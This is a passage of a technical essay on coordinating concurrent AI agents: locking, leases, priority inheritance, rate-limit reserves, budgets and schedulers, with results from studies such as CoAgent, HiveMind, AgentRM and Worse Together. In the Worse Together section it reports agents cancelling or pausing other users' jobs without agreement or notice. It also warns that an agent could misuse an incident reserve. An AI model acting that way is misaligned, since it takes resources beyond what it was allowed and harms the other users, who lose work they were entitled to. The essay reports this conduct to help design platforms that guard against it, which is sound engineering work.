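| Developers already have branches, tests and consistency protocols | Agents need versions of these that they can use reliably | Partly supports the objection: CAID's gain came from ordinary separate copies |

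The paper's evidence that concurrency causes most coordination failures is weaker. It cites a benchmark in which 37.2 percent of failures were premature submissions and attributes them to missing synchronisation, but an agent could also submit too early through poor judgement. The paper discusses the trade-offs only qualitatively. Its four design goals are task success, compatibility, efficiency and inference cost, none of which measures how long an urgent agent waits.

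### CoAgent: repairing a plan instead of restarting it

Unlike a database transaction, a language model can judge whether a conflicting change affects its plan and then repair only the affected part. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent around this ability.

The main example uses Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines. A faulty update has given three services the wrong program image. Agent A has to find and repair all three. Agent B has to prepare a canary that uses the same image as one of the services. A canary is a trial copy, and this one will later receive a little live traffic.

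| Time (s) | Event |
|---|---|
| Start | Agent A lists the services and finds three with the wrong image |
| 4.5 | Agent B reads one service's image, which is still wrong |
| 6.1 | Agent B creates the canary with the wrong image |
| 8.2 | Agent A repairs the three services but not the canary |

Both agents report success, and the fault stays hidden until the canary receives traffic. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right image. Giving each agent its own objects to change would not have prevented the fault, because A and B never changed the same object.

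CoAgent prevents it as follows:

1. At launch, the framework gives each agent a rank. The final result must match what the agents would have produced by running one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads an object, it sees changes by lower-ranked agents but not by higher-ranked ones.
3. Writes take effect immediately. Before each one, the tool saves whatever it would need to reverse it.
4. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the framework notifies the reader. The reader decides whether its plan depends on the change and repairs its work if necessary.
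5. If two agents write to the same object in the wrong order, the framework reverses the misplaced writes and applies them again in the right order.
6. A write that nobody can reverse has to wait until all lower-ranked agents have finished.

Notifications go only from lower to higher ranks because agents that notified each other might never stop. Suppose *x* and *y* both start at 8. One agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. If each reacted to the other's every change, the numbers would keep shrinking. With ranks, the lower-ranked agent sets *x* to 4 and is finished. The higher-ranked agent sets *y* to 4 using the old *x*, learns that *x* has changed, corrects *y* to 2 and stops.

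For the evaluation, Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from an office benchmark and five from a benchmark of server faults, and wrote a conflicting task for each. They ran every pair ten times under each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model. A run counted as correct only if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Average speed compared with serial | Restarts or deadlocks per run | Time in the canary case | Canary image |
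|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 1.00× | None | 50.2 s | Right |
| No coordination | About 1.5× | None | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Two-phase locking | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks | 53.1 s | Right |
| Optimistic control | 0.93× | 0.95 restarts | 63.7 s | Right |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | None | 32.8 s | Right |

Without coordination, 13 percent of runs were correct. Optimistic control used 1.83 times as many tokens as serial execution, and CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. In the canary case, agent B received a notification when agent A repaired the service, and corrected the canary with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's write, whereas optimistic control took about 29 seconds to redo everything.

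Two-phase locking failed mainly because the agents read so many objects. Both took shared locks on the same objects, and each then waited to write until the other released its lock. Chroma had a similar problem with an earlier prototype that distinguished shared from exclusive locks, and switched to exclusive locks only. An agent that expects to change an object should therefore request an exclusive lock at the start.

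These figures come from pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to conflict, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would conflict. Correctness also depends on the model. In 5 of 100 runs, an agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. Stronger models may make fewer such mistakes, but that possibility is a poor safeguard when errors can stay hidden until release.

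CoAgent does not account for priority. An urgent agent benefits from working without locks, but its rank only determines its place in the serial order. If the guard agent has to take an irreversible step, such as cancelling a payment run, it must wait for every lower-ranked agent to finish, even the unimportant ones. Giving the guard agent the lowest rank would not solve this, because if the agent that published the bad release was still running and had a higher rank, the guard agent would not see the release it was supposed to roll back.

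### Stopping an agent but keeping its work

Escriva took a different approach for Chroma's wiki. Each agent processes one batch of documents, which can take several minutes. The agent locks each page exclusively when first reading it and saves each edit immediately. If an older batch needs a page that a younger batch has locked, the younger one stops, releases its locks and tries again later. A younger batch that needs a page locked by an older one waits. Batches only wait for older batches, so they cannot deadlock.

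A stopped agent's finished edits stay in the wiki. When the agent tries again, it can see from the source labels which facts it has already added. This avoids paying for the same reasoning twice, and it works because a partly updated wiki is still useful, while a half-finished deployment may not be.

A stopped batch keeps its original arrival time, so it eventually becomes the oldest and gets its turn. But ranking by age is wrong for urgent agents. A guard agent that has just received an alert is the youngest and would have to wait for all the others. The designer could rank by priority first and use age only to break ties. Urgent agents would then never wait for less urgent ones, and deadlock would remain impossible as long as the ranks stayed fixed. Low-priority agents might be stopped repeatedly, so this rule suits work they can easily resume.

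### A lock manager that respects priority

The guard agent's locks need stricter rules. A lease expires unless its holder renews it, so a crashed agent cannot block the others forever. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes leases for AI agents that share laboratory instruments. An agent that cannot get an instrument learns who holds the lease and when it expires. As an optional feature, a coordinator may also cancel a task to make room for a more urgent one. The design is a specification that has not yet been implemented.

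For the guard-agent example, a lock manager could follow these rules:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent requests a lock | Apply the test from the original ceiling protocol. If the agent passes, grant the lock with a new number and a 5-minute lease |
| The holder completes a model or tool call | Renew the lease for 5 minutes, unless a more urgent agent is waiting |
| A more urgent agent starts to wait | Give the holder that agent's priority and a final deadline 5 minutes away |
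| The holder finishes, or its lease or final deadline expires | Reject further writes with the old number, undo partial work if necessary, and grant the lock to the most urgent agent waiting |

The software around the agent should renew the lock, because a model cannot act while waiting for its own next response. Renewal after each completed call shows that the agent is still running, but an agent stuck in a loop also completes calls. The final deadline stops such an agent from keeping the lock while an urgent agent waits.

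If the holder crashed before the guard agent's request, its last renewal was also before the request, so the lease expires within 5 minutes. If the holder is still working, the final deadline sets the same 5-minute limit. Under the ceiling protocol, only one lock can block the guard agent, so it waits at most 5 minutes and finishes its 2-minute rollback within 7. That leaves 3 minutes to undo the previous holder's partial work.

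Priority inheritance has to apply in every queue that the lock holder depends on. When the guard agent starts to wait, the lock manager must tell the model server and the tool servers to move the documentation agent's requests ahead of the build agents'. If the documentation agent has used up its quota of calls, it must also be able to use the guard agent's quota. Similarly, *SuperPass* (2026), a system for Android phones, labels a lower-priority lock holder when an urgent thread fails to get the lock, so that the holder can run sooner. It removes the label once the urgent thread has the lock. The system looks for a holder only after a request fails, so locks that nobody is waiting for add little work.

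### Numbered grants

An expired lease does not stop its former holder from writing. In a critique of Redlock, a locking algorithm for the Redis database, Kleppmann (2016) described a program that receives a lease with the number 33 and pauses. The lease expires, and a second program receives number 34 and writes to storage. When the first program resumes, it sends a write with number 33. The storage server rejects this write because it has already processed one with a higher number.

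A program that checks its lease just before writing can still write after the lease expires, because the program can pause between the check and the write, or the network can delay the write. In one incident at GitHub, packets took about 90 seconds to arrive. According to the documentation for etcd, a program that many systems use to manage locks, a lease also depends on the clocks of both the lock service and its users. Ordinary programs seldom pause for minutes, but agents do so whenever their model calls wait in a long queue.

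Kleppmann's server receives number 34 only when the second program writes. If the late write with number 33 arrives first, the server accepts it, even though the second program may already have read the old data. The lock manager can prevent this by sending the new number to the resource before granting the lock. Many deployment tools cannot check such numbers, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests putting a gateway in front of the resource to check them. The gateway must be the only route to the resource, so agents cannot have their own access keys.

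Numbering also does not cancel a command that the resource has already accepted. If the documentation agent starts a three-minute deployment one second before its lease expires, the deployment continues after the guard agent gets the lock. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) warns against treating a new number as evidence that the previous command had no effect. The new holder should check the service's current state before changing it.

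### When the lease is too short

Suppose the designer chose a 3-minute lease without renewal, although the documentation agent needs the deployment lock for 4 minutes.

| Time (min) | Without numbered grants | With numbered grants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The documentation agent takes the lock and reads the settings of the bad release | The same |
| 3 | The lease expires, and the guard agent starts the rollback | The same |
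| 4 | The documentation agent writes its copy of the settings and restores the bad release | The gateway rejects the write |
| 5 | The guard agent reports success, but the bad release is still running | The rollback succeeds, and the documentation agent has to start again |

Numbered grants protect the rollback but do not help the documentation agent. Each new attempt also needs 4 minutes and fails after 3, so the agent repeats the same reasoning every time and never finishes. If it had changed some of the settings before the lease expired, the guard agent would also see a partial update, which the lock was supposed to prevent.

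*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) describes a system for sharing documents among agents that used a default lease of 30 seconds. When response times from the model's interface rose above 20 seconds, leases expired before the model had finished, and the system discarded valid changes. Parakhin found no principled way to choose the lease length because the distribution of response times was unknown.

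The deadline at least gives the designer a range:

```
longest critical section < lease ≤ deadline − own work − time to undo
                       4 < lease ≤ 10 − 2 − 3 = 5
```

Five minutes is therefore the longest lease that fits, and it leaves the documentation agent only one minute to spare. If undoing its work took 4 minutes instead of 3, no lease would fit, and the designer would have to shorten the critical section. The lower limit is only an estimate, and if a critical section lasts longer, the final deadline still protects the guard agent but the documentation agent loses its work.

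### Interrupting a holder

The guard agent need not always wait for the final deadline. If the holder can undo its work faster than it can finish, the lock manager should interrupt it. Cancelling a model call wastes tokens but is otherwise safe, because reasoning changes nothing outside the agent. Tool calls need more care:

1. The gateway refuses any new tool calls from the holder.
2. The lock manager cancels the current model call and waits for any running tool call to end.
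3. Ordinary software reverses the completed changes, starting with the latest.
4. The lock manager records any changes it could not reverse and passes this record to the guard agent with the lock.

To make a change reversible, a tool must save a copy of the data first. Nobody can reconstruct a deleted database from the delete command, for example. CoAgent therefore builds every reversible tool in three parts, which save the old state, make the change and restore the old state. In a test with 71 server-repair tasks, CoAgent created 12 tools that made changes, and all 12 could reverse their changes. However, the tasks ran on a test cluster, where no customer could see a change before the system reversed it.

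For actions such as emails and payments, the only protection is to delay them. Mohammadi and colleagues built a system that holds such actions until the agent's whole group of changes is final. In 500 trials where something went wrong before that point, it sent no emails, while a system that relied on reversing actions afterwards sent 400. The protection depends on correct labels. When emails were deliberately mislabelled as reversible, the system that delays actions sent 300. It also ignores priority. It finalises changes to a shared resource in the order agents started, so a stalled agent holds up those behind it until a timeout.

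The right response for the guard agent depends on how far the holder has got:

| Holder | Progress | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Some settings changed | Restore the saved settings |
| Credential rotation | New key created, old key still valid | Delete the new key |
| Credential rotation | Old key already cancelled | Let the agent finish at high priority |
| Archiving | Logs copied, originals still in place | Stop immediately and keep the copies |

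The guard agent also needs permission to interrupt. *LeaseGuard* (2026) describes a system in which an agent needs a specific override to do anything destructive to the work of a healthy lease holder. Without one, the agent may have to wait. A designer using such a system should give the guard agent an override in advance, limited to its three locks.

The interrupted agent needs an explanation too. Its context still lists the changes it made, so if it is told only to try again, it might continue as if they were in place. *Position* suggests telling agents which change conflicted and with whom. The documentation agent should be told that it has lost the lock, which settings the lock manager restored, and that it must read the current release before it writes anything else.

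## Dividing rate limits and budgets

The guard agent can hold every lock it needs and still fail to roll back a bad release, because its model calls count against a rate limit and a budget that it shares with background agents. If those agents have used up the allowance, the provider refuses the guard agent's calls too. This is a priority inversion without a lock, and it is unbounded because the background agents can also use up the next minute's allowance. Priority inheritance can't restore used calls, so the designer has to divide the allowance in advance.

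An agent that finds a rate limit used up can try again within seconds, because the limit refills. A budget does not refill during the task, so an agent that finds it spent must wait until someone adds money or the next budget period begins.

### Token buckets

Many providers enforce rate limits with a token bucket, a counter that fills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Each request takes tokens out of the bucket, and the provider refuses a request if too few are left. These tokens are permits, which are easy to confuse with a model's text tokens. Limits on models often charge one permit per text token. If the bucket holds at most *b* permits and gains *r* per second, then over any *t* seconds:

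```
permits used ≤ b + r · t
```

A limit of 600,000 text tokens a minute adds 10,000 permits per second to the bucket. Suppose the bucket holds one minute's worth and background agents want 800,000 text tokens a minute. They drain the bucket about 3,300 permits per second faster than it fills, so a full bucket lasts three minutes. A two-minute load test would show no refusals. Once the bucket is empty, new permits go to whichever request arrives when enough have accumulated.

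Small requests then have an advantage. A request for 500 permits can succeed as soon as 500 are available, but a request for 5,000 has to wait for that many to accumulate while other agents keep taking them. A guard agent that has to read long logs is likely to make large requests.

*Rate limits*, a page in Anthropic's API documentation, describes a token bucket that a whole organisation shares. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, so any of the three can run out first. It may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request per second, so even a short burst can cause refusals. Anthropic does not guarantee the published maximums, so reserving part of its limit protects a company from its own agents but not from a shortage at the provider.

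Caching can ease the shortage. For most models, Anthropic does not count input it has cached from earlier requests toward the rate limit. An organisation with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can therefore process 10 million a minute if 80 percent of them come from the cache.

### Six model calls during a rollback

Suppose the guard agent's rollback takes six model calls of 5,000 text tokens each, or 30,000 in one minute. The company's limit is 600,000 a minute, and its background agents want 800,000. If the provider refuses calls at random:

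```
one call succeeds:   600,000 / (800,000 + 30,000) ≈ 0.72
all six succeed:     0.72^6 ≈ 0.14
```

About 72 percent of calls succeed, but all six succeed on the first try in only about 14 percent of rollbacks. The company can fix this with a reserve, which is capacity that only named agents may use. If it reserves 5 percent of the limit for the guard agent and caps all other agents at 570,000 text tokens a minute, all six calls succeed. During the rollback, the share of the background agents' calls that succeed falls only from 72 to 71 percent.

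The calculation assumes that:

- the bucket is already empty when the rollback starts;
- each call has the same chance of success, whatever its size and whatever happened to the previous one;
- only text tokens are scarce, and the limit on requests is high enough;
- 30,000 text tokens is the most the guard agent will need in a minute;
- refused background calls do not come back.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If agents retry every refused call once a minute, the backlog grows by about 200,000 text tokens a minute. By the tenth minute, agents are requesting 2.6 million tokens against a limit of 600,000.

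| Situation | Each call succeeds first time | All six succeed first time | Average refusals per rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused calls do not return | 72% | 14% | 2.3 |
| Tenth minute, refused calls return | 23% | 0.01% | 20 |
| 5% reserve | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If each refusal delays the guard agent by 20 seconds, the agent loses 46 seconds in the first case and almost 7 minutes in the second. Either delay could make it miss its deadline, because in the worst case the locks and the rollback already take up the full 10 minutes.

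### Retries and admission control

Programs usually respond to a refusal with exponential backoff, which roughly doubles the pause after each failed attempt. A small random addition, called jitter, keeps agents that failed together from all returning at once. *HiveMind* calculates the pause after failure *k*, counting from zero, as:

```
pause = min(longest pause allowed, base · 2^k + random time between 0 and base)
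```

With a base of one second, the first five pauses last at least 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. Amazon's software libraries also limit the total number of retries. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes a second token bucket that loses permits with each retry and regains them when requests succeed. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* warns that retries without a cap can create backlogs that lead to metastable failures, in which an overload sustains itself after its original cause has gone.

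Backoff protects the provider, but it can cause a priority inversion. The agent that has failed most often pauses longest, so a guard agent on its fifth pause waits 16 seconds while a background agent that has just started takes the next free permits. Agents that ignore backoff, like those in Anthropic's experiment that asked for access 30 times a second, do even better at getting permits.

Retrying a call does not help once the budget has run out. When an account reaches its monthly spending cap, Anthropic returns the same type of error as for a rate limit, but without the header that tells a program how long to wait. A guard agent with ordinary retry software could keep repeating the call until its deadline passes, even though the call cannot succeed until the first of the next month. OpenAI also warns that retrying does not fix quota or billing errors. The software around the guard agent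 should recognise these errors and immediately switch to another account or alert a human.

Admission control avoids most refusals by deciding whether to allow each call before it leaves the company. A gateway keeps its own count of permits, lets the guard agent's calls draw on the reserve and makes other calls wait. It can count the input but has to estimate the response's length, then correct the count afterwards. Like the gateway that checks lock numbers, it works only if agents have no access keys of their own.

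### HiveMind

*HiveMind* is a gateway of this kind. Its developers built it after running 11 coding agents on one access key in April 2026. Three agents failed because of dropped connections or server errors, each after using about 45,000 tokens. The developers believe that starting the agents five seconds apart would have kept all 11 running.

The gateway combines several mechanisms. Most of them treat all agents alike, which can hurt an urgent one:

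| Mechanism | Rule | Risk for the guard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Admission control | A call proceeds if fewer than *C* calls are in progress | It waits until another agent's response has finished |
| Adaptive limit | *C* rises by 0.5 while responses are fast enough, and halves when they are slow or a call fails | Other agents' errors reduce the number of calls it can make |
| Circuit breaker | If half of the last 20 requests failed, refuse everything for 10 seconds, then try one request | The gateway refuses its calls too |
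| Rate-limit tracking | Pause agents when the provider's allowance is nearly used up | It may have to pause with the others |
| Token budget | Warn an agent at 85 percent; at 100 percent, save its state and stop it | The stopped agent may hold a lock it needs |
| Priority queue | Start tasks by priority, then lowest expected cost, then age | Priority decides when it starts, but apparently not which waiting call gets the next free place |
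| Retry | Repeat failed calls with backoff, without telling the agent | Calls take longer |

The developers tested the gateway on a simulated model server with 5 to 50 simulated agents. With 5 agents, nothing failed. In the six busier scenarios, 73 to 100 percent of uncoordinated agents failed, compared with 0 to 18 percent of those behind the gateway.

They also turned off individual mechanisms in a scenario based on the original incident. Of the 11 agents, 7 died without retries and 9 died with admission control alone. Removing admission control or rate-limit tracking made no difference, because the other mechanisms compensated. Central retries help because the gateway spaces them out, whereas agents that retry on their own may all do so at the same moment.

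The simulation exaggerates the benefit. Its uncoordinated agents gave up at the first error they could not recover from, while many real programs retry automatically. In the simulated version of the incident, 73 percent of agents died, compared with 27 percent in the actual one. The results also vary between runs: 18 percent of agents died with the complete gateway in the main test of this scenario, but none did in the test of individual mechanisms. When the developers ran ten agents on real local model servers, every agent survived with or without the gateway, which added less than 3 milliseconds per request.

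No experiment gave the agents different priorities or turned off the priority queue. The results therefore support using central retries to keep agents running, but they are not evidence that an urgent agent's requests are handled sooner.

### AgentRM

Reported failures are part of the case for treating classes of agents differently. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) examined more than 40,000 problem reports from six agent frameworks. In one case, background tasks filled all the slots for running agents, which the paper calls lanes, and blocked a high-priority user message for more than six hours. In another, one agent's runaway loop used up a rate limit and affected every agent in the system.

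She designed a scheduler with three queues, for user messages, helper agents and background work. It works as follows:

1. A new task enters the top queue, and the scheduler fills each free lane from the highest queue that has a task waiting.
2. Tasks that run for a long time or use a lot of resources move down, and the scheduler periodically moves waiting tasks back up so that they do not starve.
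3. A token bucket for each model interface limits calls, and the scheduler slows down after a rate-limit error.
4. Every five seconds, a cleanup program looks for tasks that have hung and held a lane for more than 30 seconds. It retries or ends them.

She compared this scheduler with simpler ones in five simulated scenarios. The times below are 95th percentiles, meaning 95 percent of tasks finished at least this quickly.

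| Scenario | Tasks that hang | First come, first served | Priority queue | AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 70 s | 70 s | 4 s |
| Burst | 8% | 50 s | 52 s | 47 s |
| High load | 10% | 640 s | 659 s | 323 s |
| Faulty | 30% | 563 s | 563 s | 78 s |
| Waves of errors | 5–40% | 90 s | 93 s | 43 s |

An ordinary priority queue did no better than first come, first served on this measure, because reordering the queue could not free the lanes held by hung tasks. AgentRM's advantage was smallest in the burst scenario, where only one task hung under the simpler schedulers. Taking lanes back from hung tasks therefore probably accounts for most of the improvement, although no experiment tested the cleanup program separately. The program's success also depends on the simulation's assumption that half of all hung tasks recover when retried.

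The paper's best-known figures, an 86 percent reduction in waiting and a 168 percent increase in completed work, come from the faulty scenario, although the text attributes them to high load. Under high load, waiting fell by 50 percent and completed work rose by 68 percent, but 269 of the 280 tasks were still delayed by more than 30 seconds. The paper does not report separate results for urgent tasks.

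A guard agent would need an exemption from the second step. A two-minute rollback is long compared with answering a chat message, so the scheduler could lower its priority while new, trivial requests enter at the highest priority.

### Separate allocations

Giving each priority tier its own capacity avoids relying on a shared scheduler. AWS recommends this, with each tier's agents running on separate servers. Separate servers alone would not protect model calls, because all the agents in an account still share its model capacity. AWS therefore also suggests buying a fixed amount of model capacity for agents that need predictable response times. It recommends tracking each agent's token use and setting an alarm that combines token use, the number of calls in progress and queue length. The alarm gives useful warning, but it is a poor substitute for a reserve because the bucket in the example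 empties within three minutes.

The guard agent should have its own allocation even if AWS's top tier has room for it. That tier is for agents that serve users, and their load may jump when a bad release sends thousands of customers to the support agent. The guard agent would then face the most competition just when it has to act.

On Anthropic's interface, a company can create the reserve with workspaces, which are divisions of an account with their own limits. In the example, the company would put the background agents in one workspace capped at 570,000 text tokens a minute. If the background agents use several workspaces, their caps must total no more than 570,000. Anthropic accepts caps that add up to more than the organisation's limit, so two background workspaces capped at 570,000 each would leave no reserve.

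Using a different model can have the same effect. Anthropic counts Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 against separate rate limits. If every background agent uses one and the guard agent uses the other, the guard agent has a whole rate limit to itself, though both models still count toward the same spending cap.

Reserves of this kind have worked in ordinary software. Tarjan's *Scaling your API with rate limiters* describes a system at the payment company Stripe that always keeps part of its capacity for critical requests, such as creating a charge. With a 20 percent reserve, the system refuses non-critical requests, such as listing past charges, once they fill the other 80 percent. The type of request determines whether it is critical, so customers cannot gain priority by claiming that a request is urgent.

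If Stripe's servers still fall behind, they drop traffic from test programs first and move on to more important classes only if necessary. They drop and readmit traffic gradually. Otherwise they would drop the test traffic, recover, readmit it all and become overloaded again.

### Teams that share a token budget

A company could also leave the budget in one pool and let agents work out which of them needs it most. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the most detailed test of this approach so far. Each agent served a different user, and all drew on the same limited resource. The study covers 77 scenarios in four environments, and 74 of the scenarios will form a public benchmark called MAMUBench. Two of the environments concern shared capacity. Agents share a budget of text tokens in one, called API key, and machines for testing code in the other.

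The API-key environment has 25 scenarios with 4, 8 or 16 researchers. Each researcher asks an agent to look after a set of overnight jobs, explaining what depends on them but giving no numerical priority. The budget cannot cover all the jobs. Agents can message one another, and any agent can cancel or slow down any job, including other people's. One scenario has a budget of 100 million text tokens:

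| User | Jobs | Text tokens needed | What depends on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 independent tests | 72 million | A launch decision on Monday |
| Viktor | 10 experiments, the later ones less useful | 54 million | The final version of a paper |
| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | An up-to-date dashboard |
| Rosa | One job in two stages | 90 million | Nothing yet; Friday is fine |

All the jobs start automatically within 25 minutes, so an agent that does nothing still spends the budget. At their planned speeds, the jobs together use 320,000 text tokens a minute and need 15 hours to finish. The budget would run out after a little over five hours, with almost nothing complete. A better plan would be to stop Omar's and Rosa's jobs early, finish all of Nadia's and run five of Viktor's, using 99 million tokens in total.

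Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the completed jobs, as a share of the value of the best possible plan. They compared the teams' scores with those of a single coordinator that received all the users' requests, usually in 20 runs per scenario.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Team that can send messages | 30% | 12% |
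| Team that cannot communicate | 7% | 2% |

The tests also included teams of GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and Qwen3.8-max. Larger teams did worse, and a smaller share of their agents ever acted. Between teams of 4 and teams of 16, that share fell from 66 to 10 percent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 percent for GPT-5.6-sol. On average, fewer than two of the 16 Sonnet agents acted in a run. The lower scores of larger teams were also associated with starting late and, most strongly, with spending tokens on jobs that never finished.

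Messages and thinking took no time on the simulation's clock, so time pressure does not explain these results. A real team would have kept using up its budget during the discussion.

Some agents dealt with the shortage by cancelling or pausing other users' jobs without agreement or notice. GPT and Qwen agents did this 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, presumably because someone had to cut some of the work. Sonnet 5, one of the models tested, judged whether the owner had agreed, and nobody checked its judgements against those of humans. In a company with a guard agent, only the platform should be able to cancel jobs, because otherwise a background agent might stop the rollback to save tokens.

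Adding a team lead, which had no jobs of its own, raised scores at every team size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it only gave advice. When told to rank jobs strictly by value for each unit of resource, leads beat the single coordinator in groups of 4 and 8. But every lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone, so the comparison partly reflects the instructions. Provider errors, mostly rate limits and overload, also forced Paliskara and colleagues to discard many runs, leaving only 26 of 160 in one Sonnet 5 test with eight users.

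### The same failure in a merge queue

In the merge-queue environment, four agents each had to fix a fault in a shared program and get the fix accepted before a release deadline. Every fix had to pass automatic tests on one or two shared machines, and the queue was first come, first served. In the hardest scenario, the fixes needed 130 minutes on a single machine, but only 105 were available. The best plan was to drop the least important fix, a formatting option, and accept the other three, including one for a security flaw.

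Across three scenarios, Opus 5 teams delivered 81 percent of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams 78 percent, compared with 92 and 93 percent for single coordinators. Coordinators accepted fixes almost exactly in order of value, but in the teams only 19 to 49 percent of pairs of fixes were in the right order, so a less valuable fix often went first.

The results for the hardest scenario show what helped:

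| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Agents know the release manager's priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Agents know the order, and the last fix must drop out | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 45% | 67% |
| Lead and agents know the order, and the lead immediately drops the last fix | 95% | 96% |

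A lead without guidance made things worse here. A priority order helped more, especially when someone also decided at the start which fix to drop. The rows with a priority order had only four or five runs each, so differences between them may be due to chance. The coordinator did not receive the order, so its 79 percent is not a fair benchmark.

Neither environment contains a safety-critical agent. The security fix comes closest, but the score is the total value of all finished work and does not show how often the most urgent item was finished on time. The studies therefore support setting priorities from outside the team, but they did not measure how well this would protect a guard agent. Anthropic offers newer versions of both Claude models, which may coordinate better.

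### Reserves, spending caps and unused budget

A reserve has to cover everything the urgent agent depends on. If the documentation agent holds the deployment lock and needs four more calls of 5,000 text tokens to finish, the reserve should cover those 20,000 tokens as well as the guard agent's own 30,000. That makes 50,000 a minute, or about 8 percent of the limit. The lock manager should let the documentation agent draw on the reserve until it releases the lock. The company can check the size of the reserve before enforcing it. Stripe first ran each new limiter without refusing any requests, to see which ones it would have blocked.

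The platform should use an agent's identity and current task to decide whether it may use the reserve. In the API-key environment, if there was a reserve for production incidents, the tools let an agent charge a job to it, and the only safeguard was a public record of who had done so. An agent under pressure to finish its job could easily persuade itself that its work qualified.

The budget needs its own reserve, separate from the one for rate limits. On Anthropic's Build tier, for example, all calls stop when an organisation has spent $1,000 in a month. Capping the background agents' workspaces at a combined $900 leaves $100 for the guard agent. Anthropic does not allow a spending limit on an account's default workspace, so the background agents have to run in other workspaces.

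Each agent needs its own cap as well. In a coding project that Carbowitz and Kumar (2026), in *SPOQ*, described, one agent ran the same installation command more than 100 times and spent about $15 before anyone noticed. They recommend a token budget for every task, with a warning at 80 percent, slower service at 90 percent and a halt at 100 percent. The halt needs two exceptions:

- An agent that holds a lock should get enough extra budget to finish or undo its work, since stopping it would leave the lock taken.
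- A guard agent in the middle of a rollback should trigger a call to a human at 100 percent and stop only at a much higher limit. The token use of the same task can vary widely, so an ordinary cap could stop a rollback that was going well.

Capacity held in reserve is wasted when it sits idle. With 5 percent of the limit set aside, background work that would take an hour at the full limit takes about 63 minutes. In the example, 71 percent of background calls succeed while the guard agent is idle, compared with 75 percent if there were no reserve. Tarjan reported that Stripe's reserve blocked a very small fraction of requests in one month, all of which its servers could have handled, but that it had prevented outages in other months.

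How much of this cost the company can avoid depends on how quickly it can get the capacity back:

| Reserve | Cost while idle | When others may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a rate limit | Background work is slower | Until an alert arrives |
| Model capacity bought in advance | The company pays for unused capacity | For calls the platform can cancel |
| A testing machine | Other changes wait | For tests shorter than the urgent agent can wait |
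| Part of a budget | Useful work remains undone | After a fixed release time |

A rate limit is the easiest reserve to lend. If the background agents have used the guard agent's 30,000 permits when an alert arrives, the gateway can stop admitting their calls and give all new permits to the guard agent. At 10,000 permits per second, the reserve is full again in three seconds, or slightly later if calls in progress are still producing text. This works only if the company's own gateway controls the lending, because a fixed workspace cap does not rise when the guard agent is idle.

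Money cannot be recovered in this way, so the company should release reserved money only when the urgent agent can no longer use it. Paliskara and colleagues required some of their team leads to state, for every reserve, the risk it covered and the latest time the held work could start and still finish. At that time, the lead had to give the reserve to the most valuable work still waiting, without further discussion. For example, if a fix needs 45 minutes of tests before a deadline at minute 105, nobody should hold a machine for it after minute 60.

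Adding this rule and an instruction to follow the lead's decisions changed the average score in the API-key environment by less than 1 percentage point. But the agents there knew about all the jobs from the start and had no emergencies to save for. A guard agent can receive an alert at any time, so its reserve could be useful until the end of the budget period. The company can release part of a monthly reserve as the weeks pass, but it should keep enough for one complete rollback until the new budget begins.

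## Ordering the queues at model servers and tool hosts

A reserve gets the guard agent's calls past the rate limit, but they can still wait at the server that runs the model. The earlier calculation of the guard agent's longest wait assumed that this server acts almost instantly on every priority, including inherited ones, but common server software does not do so by default.

### From prompt to answer

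A model server handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it reads the prompt in parallel, which takes a burst of computation. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on intermediate results from all the earlier ones, so the server keeps those results in a key-value cache in the graphics processor's memory. The cache grows with every token, and its final size can't be predicted because it depends on the length of the answer.

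The server works on many requests at once, as a batch. *Beyond Binary Priorities* (Vestrum, Raeesi and Roed, 2026) describes continuous batching, now the standard method, in which the server chooses which requests to include in the batch at each step. A step is one pass through the model, which reads prompts or adds one token to each answer. A short request can therefore leave the batch as soon as it finishes. Some servers also split long prompts into chunks so that reading one does not delay the answers to other requests.

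Memory is often the scarcest resource. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Justitia*, measure the cost of a request by adding up the memory it occupies at each step. For a prompt of *p* tokens and an answer of *d* tokens:

```
cost = p · d + d² / 2
```

A call by the guard agent with a 4,500-token prompt and a 500-token answer uses about 2.4 million units. A coding agent's call with a 50,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token answer uses 102 million, or 43 times as much, and a handful of such calls can fill a server.

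### Where an urgent call has to wait

Suppose a server can run 20 requests at once, each taking 10 seconds, and 120 background calls are waiting. The server starts two calls per second, so if it works first come, first served, a new call waits a minute, and the guard agent's six calls wait six minutes in total. According to *Semantic Scheduling for LLM Inference* (Hua, Ding and colleagues, 2025), most model services use this order, largely because the running time of a request is unknown.

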